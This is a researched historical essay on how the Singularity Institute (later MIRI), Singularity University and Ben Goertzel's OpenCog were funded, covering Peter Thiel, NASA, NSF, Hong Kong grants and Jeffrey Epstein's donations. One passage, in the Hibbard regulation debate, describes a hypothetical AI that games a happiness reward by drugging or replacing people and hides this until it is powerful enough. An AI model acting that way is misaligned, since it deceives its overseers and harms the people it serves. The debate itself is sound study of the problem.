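Thiel later became disillusioned with the institute, and explained why in a talk to the Oxford Union quoted in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). He recalled that in about 2003, people interested in AI were still broadly utopian. They thought a machine as intelligent as any person would be somewhat dangerous and that its builders would have to work hard to make it friendly. The institute, he said, "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology" and wanted faster progress with a little care. When he got back in touch with its people in 2015, they no longer seemed to him to be pushing AI forward, and he thought the whole thing had turned into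 "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". He felt that they had gone from transhumanism to something Luddite. He saw confirmation of this in an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky announced that humanity was not going to solve the problem of making AI safe.

Thiel was recalling events from up to twenty years before, and his account fits the institute's first years better than its later ones. Yudkowsky's principles of 2000 called for action to bring about the Singularity and opposed bans on dangerous technology. But by May 2007 the institute was using Thiel's own matching challenge to raise money for "safe, stable self-improving systems". Thiel may have paid little attention to this safety work, or may have thought of safety as a detail of building the machine. His opinion had hardened further by September 2025, when, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like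 This AI Doomer*, he told an audience that a modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

Yudkowsky's example of Alice and Bob had left out this case. Thiel and the institute had shared a goal, or believed they did, and came to disagree about how to reach it. Thiel had given more than $1.6 million over the years, but he had no way to hold the institute to the approach he had liked and could only stop giving.

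### Did the aims follow the donors?

The institute rewrote its stated purpose twice before 2013, and its main donors changed over the same period.

| Period | Stated purpose | Main known donors |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to early 2007 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI | The Atkinses, then Thiel from the winter of 2005–06 |
| From May 2007 | Develop safe, stable, self-modifying AGI | Thiel, Zahra, Cartmell |
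| 2010 to 2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, build a research community, and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology | Thiel, Tallinn, Evans and a growing number of smaller donors |

The closest match in time was in May 2007, when the institute adopted its second statement and announced the $400,000 challenge in nearly the same words. The wording is most likely similar because the same staff wrote both. No known account of the institute's history describes Thiel or any other donor asking for a change of purpose.

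The institute's most important change came at least two years before Thiel's first challenge. It had initially hoped to speed up the arrival of AI, but between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily follow human morality, which made a fast but careless project look like a threat. The institute's later shift towards caution was the opposite of what Thiel says he wanted, so adapting to its largest funder is a poor explanation for that shift.

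Tallinn's support fits the more cautious purpose better, but he gave it because the institute was already giving the warnings he wanted to hear. This looks like a selection effect, in which an organisation's message attracts donors who already agree with it. Money from people like Tallinn could have made the cautious programme easier to continue, even if none of them asked for it.

The institute also changed its aims less than the statements suggest. In 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that they were still laying the groundwork for a team that would build a Friendly AI, a project that might cost several million dollars a year. One of their main questions was how a machine could keep the same overall goal while repeatedly rewriting its own code. They studied the risks partly to prepare for a project they could not yet afford or carry out. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*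 (2012), which asked for donations to a research programme, described the institute as moving from a "movement-building phase" to a "research phase". The institute's revenue that year was $1,633,946, including $332,324 from the sale of assets.

### How DeepMind's founders reached Thiel

The institute's network also helped finance DeepMind, a company that set out to build AGI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke at the Summit in San Francisco in August 2010, the year they founded the company with Mustafa Suleyman. Few investors would then consider a company whose stated aim was general intelligence. Thiel was an obvious exception, and the Summit gave Hassabis and Legg a way to meet him. Hassabis later recalled that he first talked to Thiel about chess instead of pitching the company, because he knew Thiel had been a strong player. The approach worked, and Thiel became one of DeepMind's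 first investors.

The introduction cost the institute nothing and brought it no income, so it does not appear in any of the returns. It may still have affected AI more than anything the institute paid for in those years. DeepMind could offer Thiel the prospect of a profit and an attempt to build the machine quickly, which he later complained the institute had stopped offering. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

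## Why the Singularity Institute did not turn to government

The Singularity Institute planned from the start to rely on private money. In *The Plan to Singularity*, a proposal published some months before he founded the institute, Yudkowsky (2000) expected almost all its early income to come from wealthy individuals, mostly in Silicon Valley, and from private foundations. He ruled out venture capital because investors would probably insist on keeping the software proprietary and would not accept profit as a side effect. He named no government agency as a possible source of money and discussed government mainly as a likely opponent.

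### Money without control

Yudkowsky foresaw an adaptation effect, so he preferred individual donors, who let a charity spend their money wherever it is most needed, to foundations, which usually pay for particular projects. For example, he wanted to build an AI to teach children mathematics, and he thought many more foundations would pay for that than for his general AI work. But he would build the teaching program first only as a last resort, since it would divert research talent and delay the main project.

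Yudkowsky also worried about control by donors. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the engineers have a working seed AI and are almost ready to run it, but the funders on the board lose their nerve, start meddling in the design, and demand "Asimov Laws", fixed rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. To guard against this, he wanted contracts that would let the staff leave together and take the code with them. He held that the hardest questions about the machine's goals were engineering questions, and that if a board could settle them, a government could claim the same right.

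His plans for dealing with government were more drastic. He wanted supporters to be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI, or to evade the rules if they passed. He advised them to keep copies of their work offshore and be prepared to move the project to Australia or China. If necessary, programmers could contribute anonymously and the project could go underground. He thought a complete, enforceable ban was unlikely in the United States and expected milder measures, such as a ban on government funding or a requirement to disclose research. Given these plans, he had an obvious reason not to depend on a public grant.

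Yudkowsky declared much of the plan obsolete after he founded the institute in July 2000, but he did not become more hopeful about government. In the spring of 2001 he wrote in a message, *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, that there was "a good chance" the government would interfere and "mess up the Singularity". A mailing list on politics and technology reprinted the message.

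### The case against regulation

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in *Creating Friendly AI*, the book-length design the institute published in 2001. He expected any rules Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable", because nearly everyone who proposed rules for AI wanted some unbreakable restraint, as though the machine would naturally want to dominate people. He thought a safe design had to make the machine want to stay friendly, and that legislators would mistake the features that did this for loopholes.

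His second argument was that a law requiring friendliness would be hard to enforce. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a self-copying device encrypts its own blueprint, a safeguard that an existing set of nanotechnology guidelines recommended. It is much harder to check whether programmers have been honest with themselves while teaching an AI its values. Yudkowsky compared such a law to one requiring well-organised code, which programmers who did not understand the idea could only appear to follow.

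He relied instead on the ability of the leading researchers. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest people, who would be the most likely to solve the safety problem. A review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board.

Yudkowsky himself had described a weakness in this argument a few pages earlier. More computing power makes AI easier to build but does not obviously make friendliness easier to achieve. He expected that the skill needed to build AI would eventually fall well below the skill needed to make it safe. Success in building AI would then no longer be good evidence of competence in safety. Humanity would be safer if smarter researchers still had a speed advantage. If money mattered more, safety would depend on how widely AI researchers knew and accepted a workable theory of friendliness.

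Yudkowsky also rejected "relinquishment", the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal that humanity give up the most dangerous technologies. He had already argued that a ban would favour those who ignored it, and he added that as computers improved, even a lone programmer might succeed in building AI. He favoured choosing a good technology and speeding it up, because each new supporter would help a little, whereas a campaign for a law achieves nothing until it has enough political power to pass it. These are arguments against government control of AI, and none rules out a government grant.

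### Hibbard's critique

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the most detailed early reply. He raised four objections in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), which he posted to two mailing lists for people interested in advanced AI.

His first objection was that the institute had left out politics. He thought individual researchers might make the breakthroughs, but their ideas would reach rich organisations, which would own the largest computers and choose the machines' values. Companies would choose profit, and governments political and military power. Only a strong public movement, backed by regulation and an agency to enforce it, could make them protect everyone's interests. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 followed this path from a small group of researchers to a very rich company.

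He also objected to two loopholes. The institute's guidelines used words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" without defining them strictly, so a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself. The institute's definition of friendliness required an AI to understand most people's minds in depth, which only a superintelligent machine could do. Until an AI became superintelligent, it would learn under whatever values its programmers had picked.

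Hibbard's last objection was that the institute's model of intelligence relied too heavily on Bayesian reasoning, which updates probabilities in light of evidence, and neglected learning from experience and reward.

Yudkowsky replied within a day. He admitted that the design was incomplete and that he had no full account of how to teach an AI its values, but he conceded almost nothing on politics. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the real danger was that someone would do it by accident. People who fought over an AI's values without knowing how to instill them were, in his words, "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He believed that anyone who did know how could give the machine fair values.

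He also listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected them all. The two that mattered most for regulation were that AI would improve gradually and at about the same pace everywhere, and that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe. Hibbard denied making several of the six. He answered the objection about officials by saying that government workers already regulated the design and operation of nuclear plants.

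Ben Goertzel, who joined the discussion, thought the main disagreement was about speed. If one machine could improve itself to superhuman intelligence very quickly, regulators would have no time to act. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, and thought those first machines might be decades away. He therefore considered regulation "counter-productive" at that stage of research. In 2003, neither man wanted Congress to restrict AI research immediately.

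Hibbard also thought that once intelligent machines had alarmed voters, the US government might start a huge safe-AI project like the Manhattan Project. To suggest how large its budget might be, he cited figures including the country's $400 billion defence budget. This would have been a government project under democratic control, not a grant to the institute.

### An attempt at an enforceable rule

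Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to describe one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would make a safe singularity more likely. He said no advocate of regulation had ever done so. Three days later Hibbard offered a draft, noting that he had no practical experience of regulation. The draft covered any machine that could learn and could perform more than a set number of operations per second, perhaps 10<sup>15</sup>. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as its only goal, and a program trained by experts would measure happiness from faces, voices and body language.

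In the strict version, only a government project would be allowed to build these machines. Powerful chips would stop working if someone assembled them into large clusters without an inspection certificate, and the police would recruit informers among outlaw programmers. A milder version would license private projects and place inspectors in their design teams. Treaties would ban military use, and an international body would coordinate inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear materials.

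Yudkowsky objected that a machine could satisfy the rule by drugging people, or by replacing them with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. The machine would appear to work as intended until it was powerful enough to do either. Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would learn to associate happiness with things like family, freedom and meaningful work, just as a baby's simple pleasure in warmth and milk grows into love for its mother.

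Yudkowsky had the better argument about the goal. A machine rewarded for signs of happiness has a reason to produce those signs, and Hibbard merely assumed that it would come to care about happiness itself. But the objection does not apply to Hibbard's methods of enforcement. Governments could use chip controls, licences and inspections to enforce a better rule, or a ban.

By the end of the argument, Yudkowsky was calling Congress dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew, and Hibbard was accusing the institute of contempt for ordinary people. Hibbard also compared the institute with the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s.

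Hibbard kept pressing the point. A few days before the first Singularity Summit in May 2006, he complained that no speaker would argue for regulation, and suggested James Hughes, a sociologist who favoured democratic regulation of new technologies, as one (Hibbard 2006, *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*). The same day, he asked how anyone would enforce a friendly design without government, unless the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world (Hibbard 2006, *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*).

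The institute did not shut Hibbard out. According to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his own list of his work, it gave him a prize for the best safety paper at a 2012 conference, and he became a research associate that December. Earlier that year he had published *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, a discussion of the dangers of advanced AI with the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser. In it, Hibbard still held that the political problems of AI safety were harder than the technical ones.

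### Would public money have worked?

Readers of LessWrong discussed funding directly in about 2012. One called for "large government funding" to integrate people and their values into future AI. Under this proposal, the Singularity Institute and other advocates of Friendly AI, rather than bureaucrats, would direct the money, and a political action committee would campaign for it. The closest precedent was DARPA's early policy of funding people rather than projects, but DARPA chose the people itself.

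Another reader replied that government money can bring onerous disclosure requirements and might not be worth taking. Financial disclosure should not have troubled the institute much. It already filed public tax returns that included its leaders' pay, and in 2000 Yudkowsky had wanted to publish all its accounts. Paperwork was a more serious burden for such a small staff. According to interview notes published by Open Philanthropy (2011), a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, the institute was planning a research group partly to free scientists from teaching and grant applications. Publishing research was a harder problem, because a public sponsor would normally expect published results and the staff were wary of releasing useful methods.

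The same reader doubted that the institute's management could handle more than about twice its current income. That is a good argument against a grant of tens of millions of dollars, but it applies equally to a very large private gift. It doesn't rule out a grant of $200,000, which would have been less than Thiel gave in a good year.

In a separate discussion, an academic asked why university groups weren't working on Friendly AI. One reply was that nobody could test the idea until it was too late, and that a grant application had little chance with a time frame of at least a few decades. This is the strongest of the three reasons for American agencies, since they had moved towards tasks with measurable results. But it is too sweeping, because reviewers can judge a proof without waiting for the machine it describes, and the question of how a program could keep its goal while rewriting its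 own code was partly mathematical. De Garis had also won public money abroad for a much more speculative plan, though he had hardware to show his sponsors.

### Principle or inability

In his early writings, Yudkowsky clearly objected on principle to government control, which fits the libertarian politics of the Extropians he came from. He raised no such objection there to government money, although accepting a grant would have given an agency some of the control he feared. The LessWrong objections were practical and came from readers giving their own opinions, not the institute's policy.

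An application to a government funder would be the best evidence of whether the institute was unwilling or unable to get public money, but none is documented from 2000 to 2012, and neither is a decision not to apply. A small clue comes from Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), in which Muehlhauser mentioned "trying out grant writing to see if that works", without naming any funders. Yudkowsky had expected from the beginning to write grant proposals, yet thirteen years later the organisation still treated them as an experiment. Most likely it had seldom applied to anyone, because private donors gave it enough to continue and asked for much less in return.

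### MIRI turns to governments

The institute's attitude to restrictions changed slowly. In a summary of its approach written between 2008 and 2012, it no longer dwelt on the failings of Congress, but argued that a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce because of the benefits of AI and the advantage it would give to whoever had it. The institute therefore concentrated on developing Friendly AI.

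MIRI now asks for such a treaty, which would halt progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understand such systems much better and can secure them against misuse. Its main reason is that it now expects further AI development to end in human extinction by default. In January 2024 it announced that it had shifted its priorities towards policy and public communication in 2023. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made MIRI's case to the public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

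The old objections to a ban still apply, since a country could refuse to sign or could cheat. MIRI's view of the alternative has changed, however. In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped that a careful project would finish first, but by April 2022 he was writing that humanity would not solve the safety problem. Even a treaty with poor odds looks worth attempting to someone who expects every other course to end in disaster. MIRI has also taken up technical work on governance, including how inspectors could check that countries are obeying the rules.

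MIRI now demands more than Hibbard did. In 2003 he thought prohibiting AI was technically impossible, and wanted governments to let companies build it under supervision.

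## NASA and the National Science Foundation as hosts

Although the Singularity Institute kept its distance from government, two American agencies helped spread similar ideas. NASA gave Vernor Vinge a platform in 1993 and later rented premises to a school named after the singularity. In between, the National Science Foundation (NSF) put its name to a report with strong links to transhumanism, the movement to take people beyond their natural limits through technology. This made the singularitarians' ideas look more official, although none of it was funding for their research.

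### The VISION-21 symposium

Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. According to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the symposium was meant to stimulate thinking across disciplines about the technologies people would need to explore and develop space "over the next thousand years". Schilling (1992) posted the call for papers, *Announcement and CFP*, to several online newsgroups, seeking ideas on applying cyberspace and virtual reality to space propulsion, power and communication. The symposium took place at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, near Cleveland, although the abstract of the proceedings gives the research centre as the location.

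The organisers were a volunteer group of Lewis scientists and engineers. One of them, Marc Millis, explained their purpose with an S-shaped curve. Early work on a technology achieves little, then a breakthrough brings rapid progress, and finally the technology nears its physical limits and further effort gains almost nothing. Going further takes a different technology, as it did when ships moved from sail to steam. Millis thought established institutions were bad at switching because their expertise lay in the old technology. The group therefore held informal forums at Lewis, where listeners were given a worksheet for writing down an idea's good points before its weak ones. He admitted that the effort had not yet produced a breakthrough.

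Geoffrey Landis, the technical chairman, complained that researchers were under pressure to get a product to market within three years or see their projects cancelled. DARPA's grant holders had faced a similar demand for quick, measurable results in the 1980s.

The committee chose keynote speakers who had each made major contributions in two fields. Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University was a leading roboticist and had been among the first to propose several uses of long tethers for moving things in orbit. Vinge was a mathematician and a novelist. The other two were Carol Stoker, a NASA researcher who worked on both Mars and remotely operated robots, and Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality. The organisers thus invited Vinge and Moravec for the breadth of their work, and there is no sign that they wanted to promote a forecast about superhuman machines. The call for papers introduced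 Vinge by two of his novels, and the proceedings printed his essay alongside a paper on a rocket-engine simulator and a proposal to colonise the Milky Way.

About 75 people are on the attendee list, and more than half of them worked at Lewis or for its contractors. Registration cost $120, or $175 for latecomers (Chen 1992, *Vision 21 Symposium*). The notes from Vinge's discussion group are about sculptors' use of computers and public access to the internet. Moravec's session was closer to singularitarian interests. He described moving human minds into machines, and his listeners debated whether murder would mean the same thing if people had back-up copies.

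In the closing panel, Moravec predicted that fully automated companies would compete with one another and that their taxes would support humanity in retirement. Stoker asked whether people really wanted to build machines that would put them out of business within fifty years. Krueger replied that there was already a competition to get to "this place you don't want to go". His reply was close to Vinge's argument that competition would keep anyone from stopping.

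The panel also discussed research funding. Krueger complained that NSF had been the last to take up virtual reality. When Vinge asked what such agencies should do, Krueger said they should give junior researchers some money without requiring proposals. Moravec said DARPA's early policy of funding people rather than projects had seemed to work, but added that small grants would not have put anyone on the Moon.

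The proceedings cite a NASA contract but no sum, and nothing suggests that the agency paid for Vinge's research. He gained a respectable venue for his essay in a government publication. The copy on his university web page names NASA Lewis as the symposium's sponsor directly below the title and copyright notice, and allows anyone to reproduce the whole article. Readers who found the essay this way could easily suppose that NASA took its forecast seriously, although the organisers had only asked for bold speculation.

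### A report on improving human performance

NSF came closer to endorsing a programme. In December 2001 it held a symposium that led to *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), a report edited by two of its staff, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge. The report proposed a national research and development initiative to speed up the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Some contributors also wanted to reorganise education, from the first years of school, to teach the links between subjects.

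Contributors looked about twenty years ahead and described direct communication between brains and devices that would remove language barriers. One of them, Warren Robinett, considered running a human mind on computer hardware, which he thought would bring immortality and travel at the speed of light. The New Atlantis' *Carried Away with Convergence*, a hostile review from 2003, quotes his conclusion that "It could be done." The reviewers mainly complained that the contributors had barely considered the dangers. An early version did warn of "unpredictable catastrophe", but only as a result of the country failing to act boldly enough.

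*Transhumanism in Emerging Technoscience as a Challenge for the Humanities* (Coenen, 2014) calls Bainbridge a senior transhumanist and the initiative "heavily influenced by transhumanist ideas and activists". Coenen is a critic of the movement, but Bainbridge's writing supports the first claim. In 2004 Bainbridge looked forward to people leaving their bodies to live as data, and called the change a liberation. A later volume that he edited with Roco included a chapter by James Hughes, the sociologist whom Bill Hibbard wanted as a speaker at the first Singularity Summit. The initiative's leaders, however, condemned the ideas of Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised nanotechnology with his vision of tiny machines that could build almost anything.

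Some money did follow, but it came late and paid for much more ordinary work. In *The Future of Worker Enhancement*, Bainbridge (2025) traces an NSF budget line called Growing Convergence Research back to the 2002 report and its successors. NSF spent $5 million on it in 2018 and about $16 million in each of the next three years, for a total of nearly $53 million. Bainbridge had edited the report, so he had a reason to find it influential, and other people may also have argued for combining disciplines in the sixteen years before the funding began.

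In practice, human enhancement had come to mean improving people's ability to work. In 2018, a related NSF programme on the future of work put more than $25 million into 26 projects to improve workers' physical and mental capabilities. Its later grants supported wearable frames that help people do heavy labour, and augmented-reality training for factory staff. Bainbridge also reports that NSF's institutes for AI research cost about $249 million between November 2021 and January 2024, but found that the foundation's grants rather rarely funded studies of AI's harmful effects on society.

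### Singularity University at Ames

Singularity University, the largest public venture named after the singularity, began on NASA property. Pete Worden, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, hosted its founding conference on 20 September 2008. Its co-founders, Ray Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, announced the school to the public on 3 February 2009. Pae reported in *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* that Diamandis, who chaired the X Prize Foundation, an organiser of technology competitions, told the Los Angeles Times that the idea came from Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil and Diamandis modelled the school on the International Space University, and that university's president and one of its founders joined them.

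Singularity University taught people about new technology and did not set out to build AI or make it safe. Its main course lasted nine weeks and covered ten fields, from biotechnology to law, with AI and robotics counted as one field. Executives could take courses of three or ten days. Forty students from thirteen countries came in the first summer, according to Diamandis's *Founding of the Singularity University* (HuffPost, 2009). They had to design projects that could improve the lives of a billion people within a decade.

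Google was the first "corporate founder", and a dozen "associate founders" contributed capital, time or contacts. *Singularity University*, an archived version of the school's Wikipedia entry, puts Google's grant at $1.5 million a year, a grant the company later stopped paying. By comparison, the Singularity Institute's entire revenue in 2010 was less than $1 million. A large company could more easily sponsor a course in using new technology than research premised on the danger of that technology.

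NASA provided the school's premises under an Enhanced Use Lease, which lets the agency rent out property it is not fully using. NASA's announcement did not give the rent or the tuition fee, and neither did the school's, which SpaceRef published as *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009). Nobody can tell whether the lease included a subsidy without knowing the rent. Diamandis wrote that the school had its home "courtesy of" Worden and NASA headquarters, but this may only have been politeness.

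Worden's connection with the university caused more trouble than the lease. NASA's announcement (2009) named him as a founder and quoted him as proud to help launch the university. The agency then added a clarification to "eliminate confusion" about the description of its staff as "Founders". NASA wrote that Worden had hosted the conference, and that he and other Ames staff had advised the founders and encouraged the technical discussions. Otherwise, it wrote, no NASA employee took part in running the university, and no Ames employee had a personal or financial interest in it. Staff could still lecture or enrol there, as they could at other educational institutions.

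The distinction mattered because Worden ran the centre that was renting space to the school. If he had also been a founder in the ordinary sense, he would have been on both sides of the lease, which is probably why NASA mentioned financial interests. The clarification also distinguished renting space to the school, which committed NASA to very little, from vouching for the project as a founder would.

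By then much of the press had treated the two as the same. Keith Cowing, who edits the independent website NASA Watch, lists headlines from the first day's coverage in *Singularity University* (2009), including the Financial Times's "Google and Nasa back new school for futurists". Early that morning he searched NASA's websites and found nothing about the school. The university's press release, which began by citing NASA's support, came out about four hours before the agency's own, so newspapers had been reporting NASA's backing for hours before NASA described the arrangement.

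The clarification did not end the friendly relations. Worden spoke at the opening ceremony that summer and greeted the students with "Welcome to Starfleet".

In 2012 the school began converting to a benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. The new company took over the name in 2013 and raised $32 million from investors in 2018. According to *Singularity Group*, a copy of the later Wikipedia entry, teachers complained that year about the company's focus on profit, and in 2019 it moved its headquarters from the NASA site to nearby Santa Clara. Singularity University now says it has no formal partnership with NASA.

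### The sale of the Summit and the name

For four years Silicon Valley had both a Singularity Institute and a Singularity University, and outsiders often confused them. *The Singularity Wars*, a 2013 post on LessWrong, argues that they had almost nothing in common except the word "Singularity". The university used it to mean accelerating technology in general, while the institute meant an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky called what the university did "technoyay".

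Kurzweil was the main link between them, because he had helped found the Summit and was officially on the institute's board until 2010. A commenter who had looked through the board's minutes thought that, because of a misunderstanding, Kurzweil hadn't known he was a member for most of that time.

The two organisations settled the confusion when Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org, a sale it announced on 6 December 2012 (Singularity University, 2012). The institute would change its name and help produce some later Summits. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, said that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000 and that the money would help the institute hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

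The announcement did not state a price, but the price was probably most or all of what the institute received from selling assets that year, which was about a fifth of its revenue. The conference it gave up had brought in slightly less than that amount in 2011, before expenses.

The Singularity Institute told its supporters that most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" rather than towards daily running costs. The institute had tried out such a team a month earlier, when Yudkowsky and three others spent a week in Berkeley on one mathematical problem, partly to learn how large a team should be. They judged their result worth one to three published papers. The university thus helped pay for technical work on AI safety, although it wanted a conference and a brand and had no say over the research.

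On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) attributed the change to its agreement with the university, but the choice of name had more to do with recruitment. Researchers had told the institute that they might feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". It therefore chose a name as general as those of university laboratories, and was pleased that the name did not describe its work in detail. *The Singularity Wars* describes dropping "artificial intelligence" as a further advantage, because much of the software industry had avoided the term since the AI winter of the early 1990s.

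The sale also pleased some of the institute's donors. One past donor commented on the post that giving a stage to speakers who did not really agree with the institute had been strange, and expected to donate more now that the Summit was gone.

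## Ben Goertzel: private donations that released Hong Kong government grants

Ben Goertzel got research money from a government, but he needed a private donor's help to qualify for it. From 2010 the Hong Kong government paid most of the cost of three projects that used his AGI software, on condition that companies paid about a tenth. Much of that tenth came from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier whom a Florida court had sentenced in 2008 for offences that included soliciting prostitution from a minor.

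### From Webmind to OpenCog

Goertzel, a mathematician by training, had been working towards AGI since the 1980s. In the late 1990s he co-founded Webmind, a New York company that tried to build a thinking machine while selling software for predicting financial markets and sorting text. It ran out of money in 2001, after the dot-com crash. He and some former colleagues then started Novamente, a smaller firm that did consulting work. Novamente also helped make virtual dogs for the online world Second Life. The dogs could learn tricks by imitation and reward, but the market for virtual worlds shrank and they never went on sale.

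In the late 2000s Goertzel was also director of research at the Singularity Institute. With its support he launched OpenCog in 2008 as an open-source project, whose code anyone could read, use and change. This openness contrasted with the institute's later reluctance to publish generally useful methods.

Most AI programs of the time did one job, but OpenCog was meant to have many abilities that helped one another, according to Goertzel's (2013) *Jeffrey Epstein IV Foundation AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal*. OpenCog kept all its knowledge in one network, the "Atomspace", shared by separate processes for logic, learning skills, directing attention and pursuing goals. When one process got stuck, it could convert the problem into a form that another could handle, which Goertzel called "cognitive synergy". For instance, a robot that couldn't work out by logic how to stack some blocks might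 replay its earlier attempts in simulation. The design left many of the detailed algorithms open, and the existing software contained only parts of it.

In the same proposal, dated December 2013, Goertzel asked Epstein for $80 million to employ 80 scientists and engineers for eight years. Under the plan, after five years they would have a machine with the general intelligence of a three- to five-year-old child. Three years later, it would be able to improve its own algorithms and control a robot that passed college classes. Epstein never gave him anything close to that sum, and OpenCog grew mainly with public money from Hong Kong.

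### Nine government dollars for each company dollar

Hong Kong set up its Innovation and Technology Fund in 1999 to help local industry modernise. The Hong Kong Audit Commission's *Innovation and Technology Fund* (2013) describes the rules at the time of Goertzel's projects. A university applied, and at least two private companies had to cover at least 10% of the cost in cash, goods or both. A panel of officials, business people and academics scored the application, and the head of the government department that ran the fund made the final decision. Approval took an average of 257 days for this class of project. The fund paid in instalments as the work progressed. The university owned the results and had to submit reports every six months and audited accounts every year.

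In January 2013, Goertzel (2013) told Epstein's foundation in *Creating Intelligent Humanoid Robots Using the OpenCog AGI Architecture* that the government had approved HK$2.6 million, or about $342,000, for a two-year robot project. Companies had to add about $38,000, or 10% of the $380,000 budget, so each dollar they gave released nine from the government. The public money would pay for six junior researchers and programmers.

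Novamente provided the 10%, and Hanson Robotics contributed two humanoid robots, according to a project summary on LittleSis, a database of links between people and organisations. Gino Yu of Hong Kong Polytechnic University led the project. In a description that LittleSis also reproduces, Goertzel called himself the "lead corporate sponsor" and "very hands-on in helping direct the R&D". His own company therefore supplied the evidence that industry wanted the research he was helping to direct.

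### Where Novamente's share came from

Novamente had trouble finding the money. In a November 2013 email, *Publicity, funding, book published, AGI, etc*, Goertzel (2013) reminded Epstein that the government would put up 90% if private donations covered 10%, and thanked him for giving $20,000 the year before. He needed $45,000 by the end of December for two overlapping grants, and wrote that he would otherwise have to cash in a small pension fund from his university days. (The scanned copy reads "545K", almost certainly because the software mistook a dollar sign for a 5.)

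The email also suggests that the company's share was due in yearly instalments. If so, the first instalment on the $38,000 would have been about $19,000, and Epstein's $20,000 would have covered it.

The US Justice Department published these messages in January 2026, among about three million pages of files on Epstein. Connor Mycroft of the South China Morning Post went through nearly 800 of those pages. In *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong*, he reports that Epstein committed at least US$113,000 between 2010 and 2015, which helped Goertzel secure at least HK$8.9 million in government grants. He also states that no evidence connects Goertzel with Epstein's crimes. According to a news agency's summary of his article, published in Yeni Şafak as *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants* (2026), Epstein gave to Humanity+, a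 transhumanist nonprofit that Goertzel has chaired, and Humanity+ passed the money to Novamente. Novamente then acted as the "industry sponsor" for three projects at the university.

At a ratio of nine to one, companies would have had to put in about US$127,000 to release the government's HK$8.9 million (about US$1.14 million). If all of Epstein's US$113,000 went towards the company share, he paid 89% of that share.

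Epstein's involvement was not entirely hidden. In October 2010, two years after his conviction, OpenCog announced the first of these projects and wrote that Novamente was supplying its part of the $380,000 budget "in collaboration with Epstein Interests and Humanity+". An official who read the announcement could have asked who Epstein was. LittleSis' *M-Lab Hong Kong Polytechnic University and OpenCog Foundation have/had a generic relationship* preserves the announcement.

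### What Epstein gave in all

Goertzel published his own account, *Goertzel vs Epstein*, in February 2026. It puts the total at about $360,000 over seventeen years and lists the gifts, mostly reconstructed from the released emails.

| Year | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Research fellowship at the University of New Mexico | $100,000 |
| 2009 | Six months' work on a book (about $50,000), a conference ($10,000) and a videographer ($2,000) | $62,000 |
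| 2011 | AGI work, through Humanity+ | $10,000 |
| 2013 | Company share of a Hong Kong grant ($20,000) and a gift through Humanity+ ($30,000) | $50,000 |
| 2014 | Company share ($45,000) and an AI laboratory in Ethiopia ($25,000) | $70,000 |
| 2015 | Company share ($35,000) and analysis of medical data ($30,000) | $65,000 |
| 2016 | Drinks and snacks at a conference | $3,000 |

The items add up to $360,000, but Goertzel wrote in the same essay that about $100,000 came after Epstein's 2008 sentencing and the rest before. In his list, $100,000 came before the sentencing and $260,000 (72%) came after. He may have swapped the two figures. The mistake matters because it makes most of the funding appear to predate the conviction.

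Goertzel's list agrees well with the newspaper's figure for the Hong Kong money. The three gifts he labels as company share total $100,000. The $10,000 from 2011 probably belongs with them, since he asked Epstein that year for exactly that sum to meet a sponsorship requirement. But the list is probably incomplete, because it shows nothing for 2010, when OpenCog publicly named Epstein's company as a funder.

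At least one item may not have been a gift. Justice (2026), a writer who has been reading the files, found a $30,000 invoice from 2015 in which Novamente charged an Epstein company for software to analyse genetic data. The amount, year and subject match the medical-data "donation" on Goertzel's list. Some larger sums in the files don't belong in the total. According to EpsteinWiki's *Ben Goertzel*, a volunteer-written profile, a proposed gift of $300,000 in 2014 did not go ahead, and $150,000 that Epstein approved for Humanity+ in 2016 was connected with another researcher's visa and salary.

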